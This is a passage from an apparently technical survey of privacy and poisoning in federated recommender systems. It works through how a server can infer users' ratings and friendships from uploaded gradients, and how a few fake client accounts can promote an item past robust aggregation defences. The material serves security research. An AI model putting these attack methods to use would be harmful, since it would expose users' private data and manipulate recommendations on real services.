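| Uploads compared | Unrated items still on the list | Share of the list that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 14% |
| 2 | 282 | 37% |
| 3 | 80 | 68% |
| 4 | 23 | 88% |
| 5 | 6 | 96% |

An average client also takes part three times over FedGNN's three epochs. Like the budget figure, these numbers are calculated from the published settings, not measured in an attack.

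A larger catalogue makes the problem worse, because a decoy is less likely to come up twice. Epinions has 261,246 items, and an average user has rated 42 of them. With 1,000 decoys per upload, two uploads from the same user would share only about four unrated items, so the user would have rated more than 90% of the items in both. Large catalogues are also where FedGNN's decoys save the most bandwidth.

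The calculation assumes that the server receives uploads individually and knows which ones come from the same client. It also assumes that the client draws new decoys each time, with equal probability, and sends all its real items in every round. Wu and colleagues do not say outright that the decoys are new each time, but they describe the sampling as part of the gradient step, which a client repeats in each round, so that is the natural reading. *BGTplanner* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used FedGNN to test a way of managing privacy budgets, and its clients redrew the decoys every round, using only 50 on MovieLens-100K. If a client trained on all its available ratings each time, fewer than two decoys would on average appear in both of two uploads, and training could last for 100 rounds.

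The assumption that every upload includes all the real items is less certain. In FedGNN's pseudocode, the client selects a mini-batch, a sample of its data, for each gradient calculation. If the client also leaves the other items out of the graph, their rows are missing from that upload, and a server that keeps only the items that appear every time would wrongly discard them. The server would then have to count how often each item appears and look for frequencies that random decoys would not produce. If the client keeps the whole graph and samples only the ratings it tries to predict, the attention layer still uses all the rated items, so they generally all receive non-zero gradients.

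A client could prevent the comparison by choosing its decoys once and keeping them. The same 1,166 rows would then appear in every upload, and the ratio would stay at about 7. But when the user rated another film, there would be a 72% chance that it was not already a decoy. Its row would then appear in the uploads for the first time, and the server could infer that the user had just rated it. To hide this, the client would have to introduce new decoys at unpredictable times, which would again help the server separate old decoys from real items.

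If the decoys stay fixed, the server can also compare each row's values across rounds. A real row changes as the model learns to predict that rating, whereas a decoy's values are random each time. The noise may hide the difference in a single round, but a server could average over many rounds. Randomly chosen decoys may also be implausible, since a user's real items tend to be popular or similar to one another. Wu and colleagues suggest choosing decoys from items that the service displayed and the user ignored, but they used random items in their experiments.

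*Personalized and Multi-View Representation for Federated Cold-Start Recommendation* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a closely related argument about a recommender without a graph. Many federated recommenders train on items the user interacted with and on a random sample of other items, which serve as negative examples. The sampled items also receive non-zero gradients, so they incidentally act as decoys. Lim and colleagues note that one round does not reveal for certain which items the user interacted with, but that those items may stand out over many rounds as the negative examples change. They present this as a reason to add noise and do not measure how well such an attack would work.

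### How later systems count the budget

Privacy budgets add up across uploads, so even a correct budget for one upload is a poor measure of the total privacy loss when each client sends dozens or hundreds. Designs published since FedPerGNN differ in whether their budgets cover the whole of training.

In their BGTplanner experiments, Zhang and colleagues give each client a total privacy budget, by default ε = 10 for at most 100 rounds. A client stops taking part when it has used up its budget. For Laplace noise, they add up the budgets of the rounds. For Gaussian noise, they calculate the total with Rényi differential privacy, which gives a tighter result. Their planner predicts how much each round will improve the model and sets how much of the budget to use in it.

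This stricter accounting reduced accuracy sharply. FedGNN had lost little accuracy, but its protection was far weaker. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the ratings to lie between 0 and 1 and grouped the 6,040 users of MovieLens-1M into 605 clients. Without noise, the error was 0.2006. With the planner and a total budget of 10, it rose to 0.3135 with Gaussian noise and 0.3484 with Laplace noise, and the other ways they tested of dividing the budget did worse. The ratings in MovieLens-1M have a standard deviation of about 1.12 stars, or at most 0.28 on the rescaled range, so predicting the average rating for every user and film would have given a smaller error than either noisy model.

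The privacy budget in these experiments also doesn't cover the identifiers of the items each client trained on, which clients upload so that the server can combine the right rows. Zhang and colleagues assume that existing methods such as pseudo items will disguise these identifiers.

*FastPFRec* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), another graph recommender, has no comparable privacy budget. Each client adds false edges to its own graph, linking the user to about 10% of the items they never interacted with. The client trains on these edges as if they were real, so the model produces the decoys' gradients, which may make them more convincing than FedGNN's random rows. The client then adds Laplace noise of scale 0.1 to its parameters. On a large set of location check-ins, the noise lowered the ranking-quality score by only about 4%. But the published algorithm does not clip the parameters before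 adding the noise, so two uploads can differ by any amount, and a noise scale of 0.1 does not correspond to any particular ε.

Lim and colleagues use a sounder method for each step of training. The client limits the L2 norm of its whole table of item gradients and adds Gaussian noise, which is the right kind of noise for that norm. It also adds noise to the rows of unused items, so the server can't identify the used items simply by checking which rows are present. However, their proof covers only one local step, while training on CiteULike, a dataset of research articles, lasts 300 rounds, with every user taking part in each.

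At the strictest setting, ε = 4 per step, the basic rule gives a total ε of 1,200 if each round has one step. A tighter accounting rule for Gaussian noise gives about 190, calculated from the published settings. Even so, the noise reduced accuracy. The share of relevant new articles that appeared in a user's top ten recommendations fell from 29.3% to 22.7%. On XING, a set of job recommendations, the share fell from 15.3% to 8.6% after 400 rounds.

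Pham and colleagues observe that practical budgets for local differential privacy tend to be "in the hundreds", because smaller ones make models much less useful. Budgets of that size give almost no mathematical guarantee, so researchers have to test attacks against the noisy updates to judge the protection.

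## 2021: FeSoG adds social links and a shared table of users

FedGNN's clients learn from anonymous users who rated the same items. FeSoG, which Liu and colleagues described in November 2021 as the first federated framework for social recommendation, also learns from the people a user knows or trusts. Each client stores its user's ratings and list of friends. The client needs the friends' embeddings to average over them, so the server keeps a shared table of embeddings with one row for every user. Updates to this table can reveal who is friends with whom.

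### From the download to a prediction

At the start of a round, the server picks a batch of clients, for example 128, and sends them the network's weights and the complete embedding tables for users and items. Each client looks up the rows it needs. Requesting only the rows for a user's friends would reveal the friend list to the server, so downloading the full tables protects the user at this step. But the download is large. With 32 numbers per embedding and four bytes per number, the two tables for Epinions take about 36 megabytes.

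The full download also gives every client an embedding for every user. The rows can't be anonymous, because Ana's device has to identify which one is Ben's. Someone with a single account on such a service could therefore look up the embedding of any user whose identifier they know.

The client then combines the rows with attention layers. For Ana and her friend Ben, the layer computes a score

o(Ana, Ben) = LeakyReLU( a · [ W₁e(Ana) , W₁e(Ben) ] )

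where e is an embedding from the shared table, W₁ and a are learned weights, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. A softmax function turns the scores of all Ana's friends into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The client weighs Ana's items in the same way, with separate learned weights.

Another attention step decides how much the friends, the items and Ana's own embedding each count:

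h = γ_s × e(Ana) + γ_u × (weighted average of friends) + γ_t × (weighted average of items)

In the earlier example, Ana's embedding is (2, 0), the mean of her two films' embeddings is (1.5, 1), and Ben's embedding is (1, 2). If we again leave out the learned matrices and use weights of 0.5 for Ana, 0.3 for the films and 0.2 for Ben, Ana's final embedding is h = (1.65, 0.7). The predicted rating for film R is the dot product of h and the film's embedding, or 2.7 stars. The client computes h locally and doesn't upload it.

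### Pseudo items with made-up ratings

FedGNN hides the rated items by generating random gradient rows for unrated ones. FeSoG's clients instead train on made-up ratings for some unrated items. Each client picks these pseudo items at random, predicts the user's rating for each and rounds it to a whole number. For film R, the prediction of 2.7 becomes a rating of 3, and the resulting error of 0.3 makes the gradient row non-zero. Liu and colleagues tried between 10 and 1,000 pseudo items and suggest 100 for Ciao.

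The published equations suggest that a server could often tell the pseudo items from the rated ones. A pseudo item appears only in the training error, while a rated item is also a neighbour in Ana's graph and helps determine h. Before noise is added, every pseudo item's row is therefore a multiple of h, while a rated item's row has an extra part that generally points in a different direction. The table adds another unrated film, S, with embedding (1, 1), to the example. It assumes that Ana gave P 5 stars and Q 2 stars, treats the attention weights as fixed, and leaves out a factor common to every row.

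| Film | Status | Rating used | Prediction | Error | Uploaded row | Second number ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | rated | 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 | (3.15, 0.89) | 0.28 |
| Q | rated | 2 | 3.05 | −1.05 | (−1.39, −1.04) | 0.75 |
| R | pseudo | 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | (0.50, 0.21) | 0.42 |
| S | pseudo | 2 | 2.35 | −0.35 | (−0.58, −0.25) | 0.42 |

With 100 pseudo items, 100 rows would lie along one line and the rest would not. The rows also differ in length, because rounding to the nearest whole number changes a prediction by at most 0.5, whereas FeSoG's typical error on real test ratings from Ciao is 1.91. Errors on the ratings it trained on are probably smaller, but rated items would still tend to have longer rows. FedGNN's random decoys avoid both problems because they resemble the real rows in pattern and size.

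The client also reports how many items it trained on, and the server uses this number to weight the client's update. In the published algorithm, the number is the total of pseudo items and rated items. If every client uses 100 pseudo items and Ana's client reports 139, she has rated 39 items. A client could hide how many items its user has rated by adding pseudo items up to a fixed total, such as 500, instead of adding a fixed number.

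Comparing a client's uploads works at least as well against FeSoG as against FedGNN. Each time a client trains, it draws new pseudo items but uses its whole local graph, so the rated items appear in every upload. On Ciao, which has 104,975 items, two uploads with 100 pseudo items each would share only about 0.1 unrated items on average. The server could also use the reported count to tell when it had found all the rated items.

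### Ratings when the server holds the user's embedding

FeSoG's server stores each user's base embedding, without which attention would make ratings hard for it to calculate. Once the server knows which items and friends are in Ana's graph, it can repeat her device's calculation and obtain the attention weights, h and the predicted rating for every item.

Only her ratings are then unknown. They affect the gradients through the prediction errors. Each gradient is a weighted sum of these errors, with weights the server can calculate, multiplied by a factor common to all the gradients. The server can find this factor from any pseudo item, because it can work out that item's rounding error. It can then solve a set of linear equations for the errors and add each error to its prediction to get the rating. With clipping and noise, the server could only estimate the ratings.

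This attack and the ways of spotting pseudo items are calculated from the equations. Liu and colleagues assume honest-but-curious participants but don't test how much such a participant could learn or run any other attack. The 2023 paper *Turning Privacy-preserving Mechanisms against Federated Learning* attacked FeSoG with malicious clients that used the pseudo items to poison the model.

### Friends in the uploaded user table

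Only Ana's own row and her friends' rows in the user table affect her prediction error, so the non-zero gradient rows reveal who her friends are, just as they reveal which items she rated in the item table. FeSoG has no pseudo friends to hide the real ones.

If a client uploads only the rows it used, the server can read the user's complete friend list, which has about 15 friends on Ciao and 20 on Epinions. As with items, noise doesn't hide which rows are present. The server also knows which client sent the upload, so it learns both ends of each social link.

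Liu and colleagues don't specify whether clients also send noise for the unused rows, but their rule for combining updates suggests that clients don't. For each user's row, the server divides the weighted sum of the gradients by the number of interactions involving that user. To calculate that number, the server must identify which clients used the row, and these are the user's own client and the clients of people who list that user as a friend.

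A client could instead upload the full user table with noise added to every number. Strangers' rows would then be non-zero too, so the server would have to look for a pattern in the noisy values. On Epinions, with 32 numbers per row, the user table would take only 2.3 megabytes, since most of the 36 megabytes are item embeddings.

Suppose each of the 32 numbers in a friend's row is 0.02 or −0.02 before noise, and the server knows the signs. It flips the numbers that were negative before noise and adds up the row. Without noise, the total would be 0.64 for a friend and 0 for a stranger. Laplace noise of scale 0.1, the strength in FeSoG's experiments, gives the total a standard deviation of 0.8, so one upload isn't enough to pick out 20 friends among 18,069 users. Over 100 uploads, a friend's expected total grows to 64, while the standard deviation grows only to 8. A cut-off of 32 would then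 miss almost no friends and include, on average, fewer than one stranger.

The gradient size in this example is invented. Real gradients change during training, which would weaken the test, but the server could estimate their signs from the user's own row, which depends on the same prediction errors. On a service where people take part in training only once or twice, uploading full noisy tables would protect social links far better than uploading selected rows.

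Pseudo friends would help less, because they have the same weakness as pseudo items when the server compares uploads. If a client added 100 random users to each upload on Epinions, two uploads would share fewer than one of those random users on average.

The user table also carries information to other clients. When Ana's device trains, its update changes Ben's row to better predict her ratings. Ben's embedding therefore depends partly on what Ana likes, even if his device never trains. Other updates in the round may change the same row, so a client that downloads the next table can't easily tell whose ratings caused the change.

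### Noise scaled by the mean gradient

Gradients differ greatly in size between parameters and shrink as training goes on. Liu and colleagues argue that a constant amount of noise is therefore unsuitable, and propose

g̃ = clip(g, δ) + Laplace( 0, λ × mean(g) )

This formula makes the amount of noise depend on the private data, which breaks the guarantee of local differential privacy. For example, if a client's gradients are (0.3, −0.3, 0.1, −0.1), FeSoG's clipping limit of δ = 0.3 leaves them unchanged. Their mean is zero, so the noise is also zero and the client uploads its exact gradients. Another set of ratings would almost certainly not produce the same upload, so the guarantee doesn't hold for any finite ε.

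A negative mean causes a different problem, because a Laplace distribution can't have a negative scale. Working software must therefore change the formula, perhaps by averaging absolute values. The four gradients would then have a mean absolute value of 0.2 and, with λ = 0.1, a noise scale of 0.02. But the scale would still depend on the data. Suppose Ana's real ratings give a scale of 0.02 and another possible set gives 0.01. For a noisy number y far from zero, the ratio of the two probability densities grows roughly in proportion to e^(50|y|). The ratio has no upper limit, so there is still no finite ε.

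If the client averages over the complete tables, the zero rows make the noise even weaker. An average Epinions user with 100 pseudo items has about 160 non-zero rows out of 279,315. Including the zero rows would make the mean, and therefore the noise, more than 1,000 times smaller. The friends' rows would then stand out even in a full upload.

It is unclear which noise formula the experiments used. The text proposes noise scaled by the mean, and *Turning Privacy-preserving Mechanisms against Federated Learning* describes FeSoG the same way, but the published algorithm refers to the earlier constant-noise formula. For gradients with a mean of 0.02, the noise scale is 0.002 in the scaled version and 0.1 in the constant version. At these settings, constant noise has a valid privacy budget of ε = 6 for a single number, so changing that number can make a given output up to about 400 times more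 likely. The budget for a whole upload is much larger, as with FedGNN.

### Errors close to a constant guess

Liu and colleagues trained each model on 60% of the ratings, used 20% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 20%. The table gives root mean square errors. FilmTrust's ratings in this experiment run from 1 to 8, so its errors aren't comparable with those for the other two datasets.

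| Method | Ciao | Epinions | FilmTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best centralised method | 0.972 | 1.050 | 1.678 |
| Encrypted matrix factorisation | 2.422 | 2.069 | 2.795 |
| FedGNN | 2.020 | 1.835 | 2.130 |
| FeSoG | 1.914 | 1.797 | 2.094 |
| FeSoG without pseudo items | 1.903 | 1.705 | 2.083 |

FeSoG had lower errors than the other two federated methods. Compared with FedGNN, its errors were 5.3% lower on Ciao, 2.1% lower on Epinions and 1.7% lower on FilmTrust. But all three methods did very badly. Always guessing 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 gives an error of at most 2. FedGNN's error on Ciao is higher than that, as are both errors of encrypted matrix factorisation on the five-star datasets.

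FeSoG may also be worse than the constant guess. Always guessing 3 would have an error as high as FeSoG's 1.914 on Ciao only if at least 89% of the test ratings were 1 or 5. On Epinions, at least 74% would have to be. Ratings that extreme would be unusual, so the constant guess would probably have beaten FeSoG on Ciao and may have done so on Epinions.

Accuracy lost to privacy protection doesn't explain these results. Encrypted matrix factorisation adds no noise, so it should be about as accurate as the ordinary version. The amount of training data doesn't explain them either. *GDSRec* (2022) tested eleven centralised models trained on 60% of Ciao, and their errors ranged from 0.98 to 1.20, with a plain matrix factorisation model at the upper end. Wu and colleagues found FedGNN only 1.9% worse than the best centralised method on MovieLens-1M, but here its error on Ciao is about twice as high.

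The starting values may be part of the problem. Liu and colleagues drew all parameters from a standard Gaussian distribution. Each embedding has 16 numbers, so the dot product of two random embeddings has a standard deviation of 4, and the first predictions could be off by many stars. The average item on Ciao has fewer than three ratings, and only 60% of these are in the training set, so training may have hardly changed the embeddings of many test items. This explanation is untested, but it would also account for the encrypted method's poor results.

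Removing the pseudo items lowered FeSoG's error by 0.6% on Ciao, 5.1% on Epinions and 0.6% on FilmTrust. This conflicts with the paper's argument that the made-up ratings for these items also improve training by giving the model more data. On Epinions, the accuracy lost to the pseudo items was larger than FeSoG's gain over FedGNN.

The experiments also don't show how much the social links improved recommendations. Liu and colleagues tested FeSoG without pseudo items and with simpler attention, but not without social links. Comparing FeSoG with FedGNN doesn't isolate the effect of the links either, because the two systems differ in several other ways, so we can't tell whether the gain justifies the added risk of exposing friendships.

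### Later ways of protecting social links

Few later federated recommenders use social links. In their 2025 survey, Zhang and colleagues list only FeSoG, T-PriDO and DFSR under social recommendation. Liu and Chen's SFedRec, a more recent system, uses a graph neural network to predict what a user wants during the current session from that session's activity, the user's long-term tastes and their social connections. It relies on local differential privacy for protection.

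Noise that hides friendships also makes recommendations based on them less accurate. If Ana's only friend is Ben and the system recommends what her friends like, its suggestions reveal something about Ben. To hide the friendship, the system would have to make almost the same suggestions without him. *Personalized Social Recommendations* (2011) proved lower bounds on the accuracy any differentially private system must lose if it bases recommendations only on the social network. Good private recommendations were possible only for a small share of users or with weak privacy settings. The result doesn't apply directly to FeSoG, which also uses ratings, but it suggests that people with few friends and few ratings, whom social links are supposed to help most, would be the hardest to protect.

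Cryptography can hide social links during training without adding noise. In Sun and colleagues' comparison of privacy methods, homomorphic encryption is the only one listed as protecting social features. Some designs are for two companies, one holding ratings and the other a social network. *Secure Social Recommendation based on Secret Sharing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) lets the companies multiply their tables together without showing each other the raw data. It splits each number into random-looking pieces that reveal nothing separately. *P4GCN* (Wang, Peng and Wang, 2024) does something similar for a graph neural network, using encryption.

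*PADER* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, January 2026) is closer to FeSoG because individual users keep their own friend lists. It removes the central server and lets each user train directly with each seller. The user's ratings, embedding and friendships stay private, as do the seller's item embeddings. PADER doesn't hide interactions, because each seller still knows who bought its products.

PADER uses a matrix factorisation model called SoReg, which adds a penalty when friends have different embeddings:

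(λ_S / number of friends) × sum over friends of ‖ e(user) − e(friend) ‖²

The squared distance between Ana at (2, 0) and Ben at (1, 2) is 1² + 2² = 5, so training pulls Ana's embedding towards Ben's. The updates need only addition and multiplication. The seller holds the secret key to a Paillier encryption scheme. The user's device calculates with the seller's encrypted numbers, and random masks hide the intermediate results. Friends' devices also take part in the calculation.

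PADER took less than three hours to make one pass over about 500,000 ratings, and about one second to process a user with hundreds of ratings. Encryption adds no noise, so PADER should be nearly as accurate as ordinary SoReg. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, centralised SoReg had an error of 1.007 on Ciao, about half of FeSoG's. But FeSoG's attention layers could not run on PADER's protocol without changes, because softmax requires exponentials and division.

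## 2021–2026: fake clients that promote an item

A seller with fake accounts on a federated recommender can promote a product by uploading updates that change the product's row in the shared item table. The first such attack, in 2021, used hundreds of fake accounts on a dataset of about 6,000 users. By 2025, an attack on the same dataset needed six fake accounts. Nearly all the evidence on these attacks comes from recommenders that don't use a graph.

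### Why a few accounts can be enough

Any client can change any item's row, and the server can't check whether the client's user has interacted with that item. Most rows also get few honest updates, since an average item on Epinions has only about three raters. If the server picks 128 clients per round and an attacker owns 18 accounts, or 0.1% of the total, at least one fake client takes part in about 12% of rounds, while someone who has really rated the item takes part in about 2%. The server therefore usually has no update from a real rater to average with the fake client's update. This calculation leaves out honest clients that draw the item as a negative example, whose updates would partly counteract the attack.

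*Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern sparse aggregation. In most other federated learning, such as training an image classifier, every client updates every parameter, so thousands of honest updates dilute those of 18 fake clients.

### Attacks that use popularity or public activity

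Recommenders tend to suggest popular items to everyone, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PipAttack*, used this tendency to promote an obscure one. Their attacker must know roughly how popular each item is, which shops and music services often display. The attacker sorts the items into three popularity classes and trains a small classifier to recognise an item's class from its embedding. Each fake client then looks for an update that minimises

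L = L_exp + α × L_pop + γ × L_dis

L_exp falls as the fake users' predicted scores for the target item rise. L_pop falls as the classifier assigns a higher probability to the target belonging to the most popular class. At a probability of 10%, L_pop is −ln 0.1 = 2.3, and at 90% it is 0.1. L_dis is the distance between the crafted update and the average of the updates the fake clients would have sent after normal training, so it limits how unusual the upload looks.

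Zhang and colleagues tested PipAttack on neural collaborative filtering, which feeds the user's and item's embeddings into a small neural network and uses no graph. The target item reached every user's top five after about 40 epochs, with 10% fake clients on MovieLens-1M and 5% on a set of Amazon phone products, or roughly 600 accounts on each dataset. They wrote that the attack also applies to graph-based recommenders but didn't test it on one.

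They targeted the item with the fewest interactions because they considered it the hardest to promote. Its low starting rank does make it hard to promote, but few honest clients update its embedding, so it is also the easiest for fake clients to change. The results may therefore overstate how easily an attacker could promote an item with thousands of ratings.

*FedRecAttack* (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022) argued that PipAttack needs too many fake users and noticeably reduces recommendation accuracy, although PipAttack's own experiments had found accuracy competitive. FedRecAttack doesn't need popularity data and instead uses the small share of interactions that people make public, such as likes and comments. The attacker already has the item table, so they can fit each user's embedding to these public interactions, much as the user's own device does with the full list of interactions.

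For each user, the attacker then compares the target's score with the lowest score on the user's recommendation list and minimises

g( lowest score on the list − target's score )

where g(x) = x if x is at least 0 and g(x) = eˣ − 1 if x is negative. If Ana's list ends with a film that scores 3.5 and the target scores 2, the loss is 1.5. If the target scores 5, the loss is e^(−1.5) − 1, or about −0.78, and no score can bring it below −1. The attacker therefore gains little from users who already see the target and concentrates on the others.

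To resemble an honest client, each fake client changes at most 60 rows, each by a length of at most 1. Rong and colleagues tested the attack on matrix factorisation, which uses no graph. On MovieLens-100K, with 5% fake clients and 1% of interactions public (about 1,000, or roughly one per user), the target item reached the top five recommendations for 94% of users. With 5% of interactions public, the figure rose to 99%.

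### Attacks that need only the shared table

Every client receives the item embeddings, and the *PoisonFRS* attack showed that these can be enough to promote an item. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* that most items are unpopular, so the average of all item embeddings should resemble an unpopular item. The attacker picks the five items whose embeddings have the lowest dot product with this average and treats them as popular. The attacker then averages those five embeddings and multiplies the result by a factor λ, normally 10, to get the embedding that the target item should have. In each round, the fake clients upload the difference between this embedding and the target item's current one.

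Suppose the attacker picks only two films, P with embedding (2, 0) and Q with (1, 2). Their average is (1.5, 1), and multiplying by λ = 10 gives (15, 10). Ana, whose embedding is (2, 0), has a predicted score of 30 for the target and 4 for P. Ben, at (1, 2), has 35 for the target and 5 for Q. The target's scores are higher than any real rating could be, but the system uses scores only to rank items. Without the multiplication, the target would score 3 for Ana and 3.5 for Ben, below their favourites. Yin and colleagues likewise found that the attack did poorly on the Yelp dataset with λ = 1 and stopped improving at about λ = 10.

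The fake clients also upload changes to 59 other items, which makes the clients look more like ordinary users. The changes are meant to keep competing items at their old embeddings, but the published formula has the wrong sign and would push the items further from those embeddings.

With 0.05% fake clients and plain averaging, the target item reached the top five for 99% of users on Steam (a dataset of video games), 73% on Yelp, and nearly all users on MovieLens-10M and MovieLens-20M. Yin and colleagues don't name the recommender they attacked or describe a graph. They state that multiplying the item's embedding by λ multiplies its score by λ, which is true of a dot-product model.

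A product that suddenly appears in almost everyone's recommendations is easy to notice. *Phantom Subgroup Poisoning* (Yan, Hao and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents Spattack, an attack designed to reach one group of users, such as older people who might buy health supplements. The attacker defines the group by a few items, such as medicines and walking canes, and targets users who have interacted with all of them.

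Each fake client generates two sets of user embeddings. It fits one set to the chosen items and similar ones, and the other to random items, with a penalty if the two sets get too close. The client then adjusts the target's row so that it scores high for the first set and low for the second. It also pulls the row towards the items that define the group, whereas PoisonFRS pulls it towards popular items.

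Yan and colleagues attacked a neural collaborative filtering model that doesn't use a graph. They used 0.1% fake clients on MovieLens-1M (about six accounts), and 0.2% on MovieLens-100K (about two) and Steam (about eight). On all three datasets, the target item reached the top five of everyone in the targeted group and of 4–6% of other users. The attack was less selective in top-ten lists, where the item reached 12% of other users on MovieLens-1M, 38% on MovieLens-100K and 58% on Steam. The groups seem to have been small. The lowest non-zero success rate of any attack on the Steam group was 1.63%, which would be one user out of 61.

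| Attack | What the attacker must know | Recommender attacked | Dataset | Fake clients | Users with the target in their top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PipAttack | Item popularity | Neural network, no graph | MovieLens-1M | 10% | 100% |
| FedRecAttack | 1% of interactions | Matrix factorisation | MovieLens-100K | 5% | 94% |
| PoisonFRS | Only the item table | Not named, no graph described | MovieLens-20M | 0.03% | 99% |
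| Spattack | Item table and a few items that define the group | Neural network, no graph | MovieLens-1M | 0.1% | 100% of the group, 4% of others |

These success rates depend heavily on the model and the training schedule. When Yan and colleagues ran PoisonFRS on Steam with about eight fake clients, it did not put the target item in any user's top five. Yin and colleagues had reported a 98% success rate with 0.03% fake clients, about one account. FedRecAttack failed on all three of Yan and colleagues' datasets. PipAttack, by contrast, reached every user on MovieLens-1M with a hundredth as many fake clients as in its original test.

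PoisonFRS may have failed because of the model it was tested on. Multiplying an embedding by 10 multiplies a dot product by 10, but its effect on a neural network's output is less predictable. The training schedules also differed, since Yan and colleagues trained for 30 epochs, while Yin and colleagues trained for 300 rounds and began their attack in the 50th. An attack that works on one simple recommender can fail on another, so these percentages may not hold for a graph network.

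### Robust aggregation and its assumptions

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. Suppose four honest clients change the first number in a popular film's row by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and a fake client changes it by 5. The average change is 1.16, almost entirely because of the fake client. The main alternatives are:

- The median takes the middle value, here 0.2. It assumes that most of the updates are honest.
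- The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end gives 0.23. It assumes that there are no more fake values than it drops.
- Krum keeps the one update that is closest to its nearest neighbours, on the assumption that honest updates resemble one another. Multi-Krum averages several such updates, and Bulyan combines this kind of selection with trimming.
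- Norm clipping shrinks every update to a maximum length, which assumes that an attacker needs long updates.
- FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates keep pointing in nearly the same direction. It assumes that accounts with one owner resemble each other more than honest users do.
- FLAME groups updates by direction, discards those outside the main group, clips the rest and adds noise. It assumes that the honest updates form the main group.

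Sparse updates weaken the median and the trimmed mean as defenses, because fake clients can outnumber the honest clients who update an item. If one honest client changes an obscure film's number by 0.1 and two fake clients change it by 5, the median change is 5. The trimmed mean is also 5 if the server drops the highest and lowest values.

In their study of sparse aggregation, Zhang and colleagues give a general condition. Let *d* be the number of honest updates to an item, *m* the number of fake ones, and α the share of fake updates that the rule can tolerate. The rule fails when

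m / (m + d) > α

For the median, α is one half, so it fails on every item that receives more fake updates than honest ones. On Steam, 5% fake clients means 197 accounts, and 97% of the games have fewer than 200 interactions. For an average item on Epinions, four fake clients would be enough to defeat the median if the only honest updates came from the item's real raters.

Counting a zero for every client that left a row unchanged wouldn't solve the problem. Zeros would be the majority for almost every item, so the median change would be zero and the model would hardly learn.

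Rules that compare whole updates are weaker here because honest users' tastes vary so much. If two users have no items in common, their item updates have a cosine similarity of exactly zero, so honest clients may not form the main group that FLAME looks for. Krum would keep one client's update and discard the rest. Zhang and colleagues left Krum out of their PipAttack tests because it reduced accuracy so much.

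Applying Krum to each item separately doesn't solve this. With *n* updates and *m* assumed to be fake, Krum compares each update with its *n* − *m* − 2 nearest neighbours. For an item with three updates, one of them assumed fake, that leaves no neighbours to compare each update with.

FoolsGold suits recommenders better because honest users' updates do differ. But people who like the same popular items might look like one person's accounts, and an attacker can disguise copied updates. PoisonFRS clients that upload in the same round send identical updates, so Yin and colleagues tried adding random noise to each. On Yelp, the target item still reached 72–79% of users. Yin and colleagues didn't test the noisy updates against FoolsGold or FLAME.

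### How the defences performed

With 20% fake clients on MovieLens-1M, PipAttack still put the target item in every user's top five under both aggregation rules that Zhang and colleagues tried, Bulyan and the trimmed mean.

Yan and colleagues tested six rules against Spattack. The table shows the share of the target group whose top five recommendations included the promoted item. As before, the recommender had no graph.

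| Defence | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Norm clipping | 100% | 60% | 33% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Bulyan | 100% | 77% | 91% |

No rule worked on all three datasets. The median stopped the attack on both MovieLens sets but made recommendations less accurate. On MovieLens-100K, the share of users whose held-out film appeared in their top ten fell from 8.2% without a defence to 6.9% with the median. On Steam, the median didn't stop the attack but made it less selective, and the share of other users who saw the target in their top five rose from 6% to 42%. Steam games average 22 interactions each, compared with 59 for films on MovieLens-100K and 270 on MovieLens-1M, so the median failed where each item received the fewest honest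 updates.

Researchers proposed HiCS, a defence for federated recommenders, in 2023 together with PSMU, an attack that uses fake users with random interactions. Yin and colleagues write that the HiCS server collects incoming gradients in a bank and releases only the largest values in each round. It clips these according to their average size and then averages them. An item's changes can therefore build up over several rounds before they affect the model.

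HiCS did little against PoisonFRS, except on MovieLens-10M with 0.03% fake clients, where it cut the share of users the target item reached from 99% to 38%. With 0.05% fake clients, the item still reached 98% of users on Steam, 74% on Yelp and 99% on both of the larger MovieLens datasets. Against FedRecAttack, HiCS lowered the item's exposure on Steam from 91% to 28% with 0.1% fake clients, but exposure on Yelp rose from 20% to 53% with 0.05% fake clients.

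The median, trimmed mean, clipping and Krum were no more successful against PoisonFRS. With 0.05% fake clients, the target item reached at least 68% of users on Yelp and 98% on the other datasets. Some of these results are hard to explain, such as a single fake client defeating the median on Steam. Honest clients also train on randomly chosen games as negative examples, so if everyone took part in each round, about 22 of them would update an average game, and one fake update could not be the majority. The server may have picked only a few clients per round, which would sometimes leave the fake client as the only one to update the target game. The paper allows for this but doesn't report how many clients were picked.

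Clipping alone may only delay an attack. In the earlier example, the goal (15, 10) has a length of about 18. With a limit of 3, as Yin and colleagues used, a fake client could move a row from near zero to this goal in about six rounds if no other client updated the row.

Yin and colleagues argue that PoisonFRS is hard to detect because the fake and honest updates to the target's row overlap in a two-dimensional plot, but the plot isn't a test of any detector. The attack also gives an item with hardly any ratings a row ten times as long as the average of several popular items' rows. A server could look for such rows in the finished table, even if secure aggregation hid the individual updates. Nobody in these studies tried this check, and an attacker could respond with a smaller λ or a method like Spattack, which doesn't rely on a long row.

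### What a graph layer could change

The most direct evidence on graph networks comes from an attack by Zhang and colleagues that aims to make recommendations worse for everyone rather than promote an item. It shares the name Spattack with Yan and colleagues' method but is unrelated to it. In the strongest form of the attack, the attacker sees all the honest clients' gradients and uploads their opposite. In a weaker form, every fake client uploads the same random noise.

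On matrix factorisation with MovieLens-1M, 5% fake clients sending noise were enough to make median aggregation fail. The model ranked each user's held-out film against 100 others, and the share of users with that film in their top ten fell by 81%, to 9%. Random guessing would give about 10%. Norm clipping limited the drop to 5% on this dataset, but on Steam the drop was 94% even with clipping.

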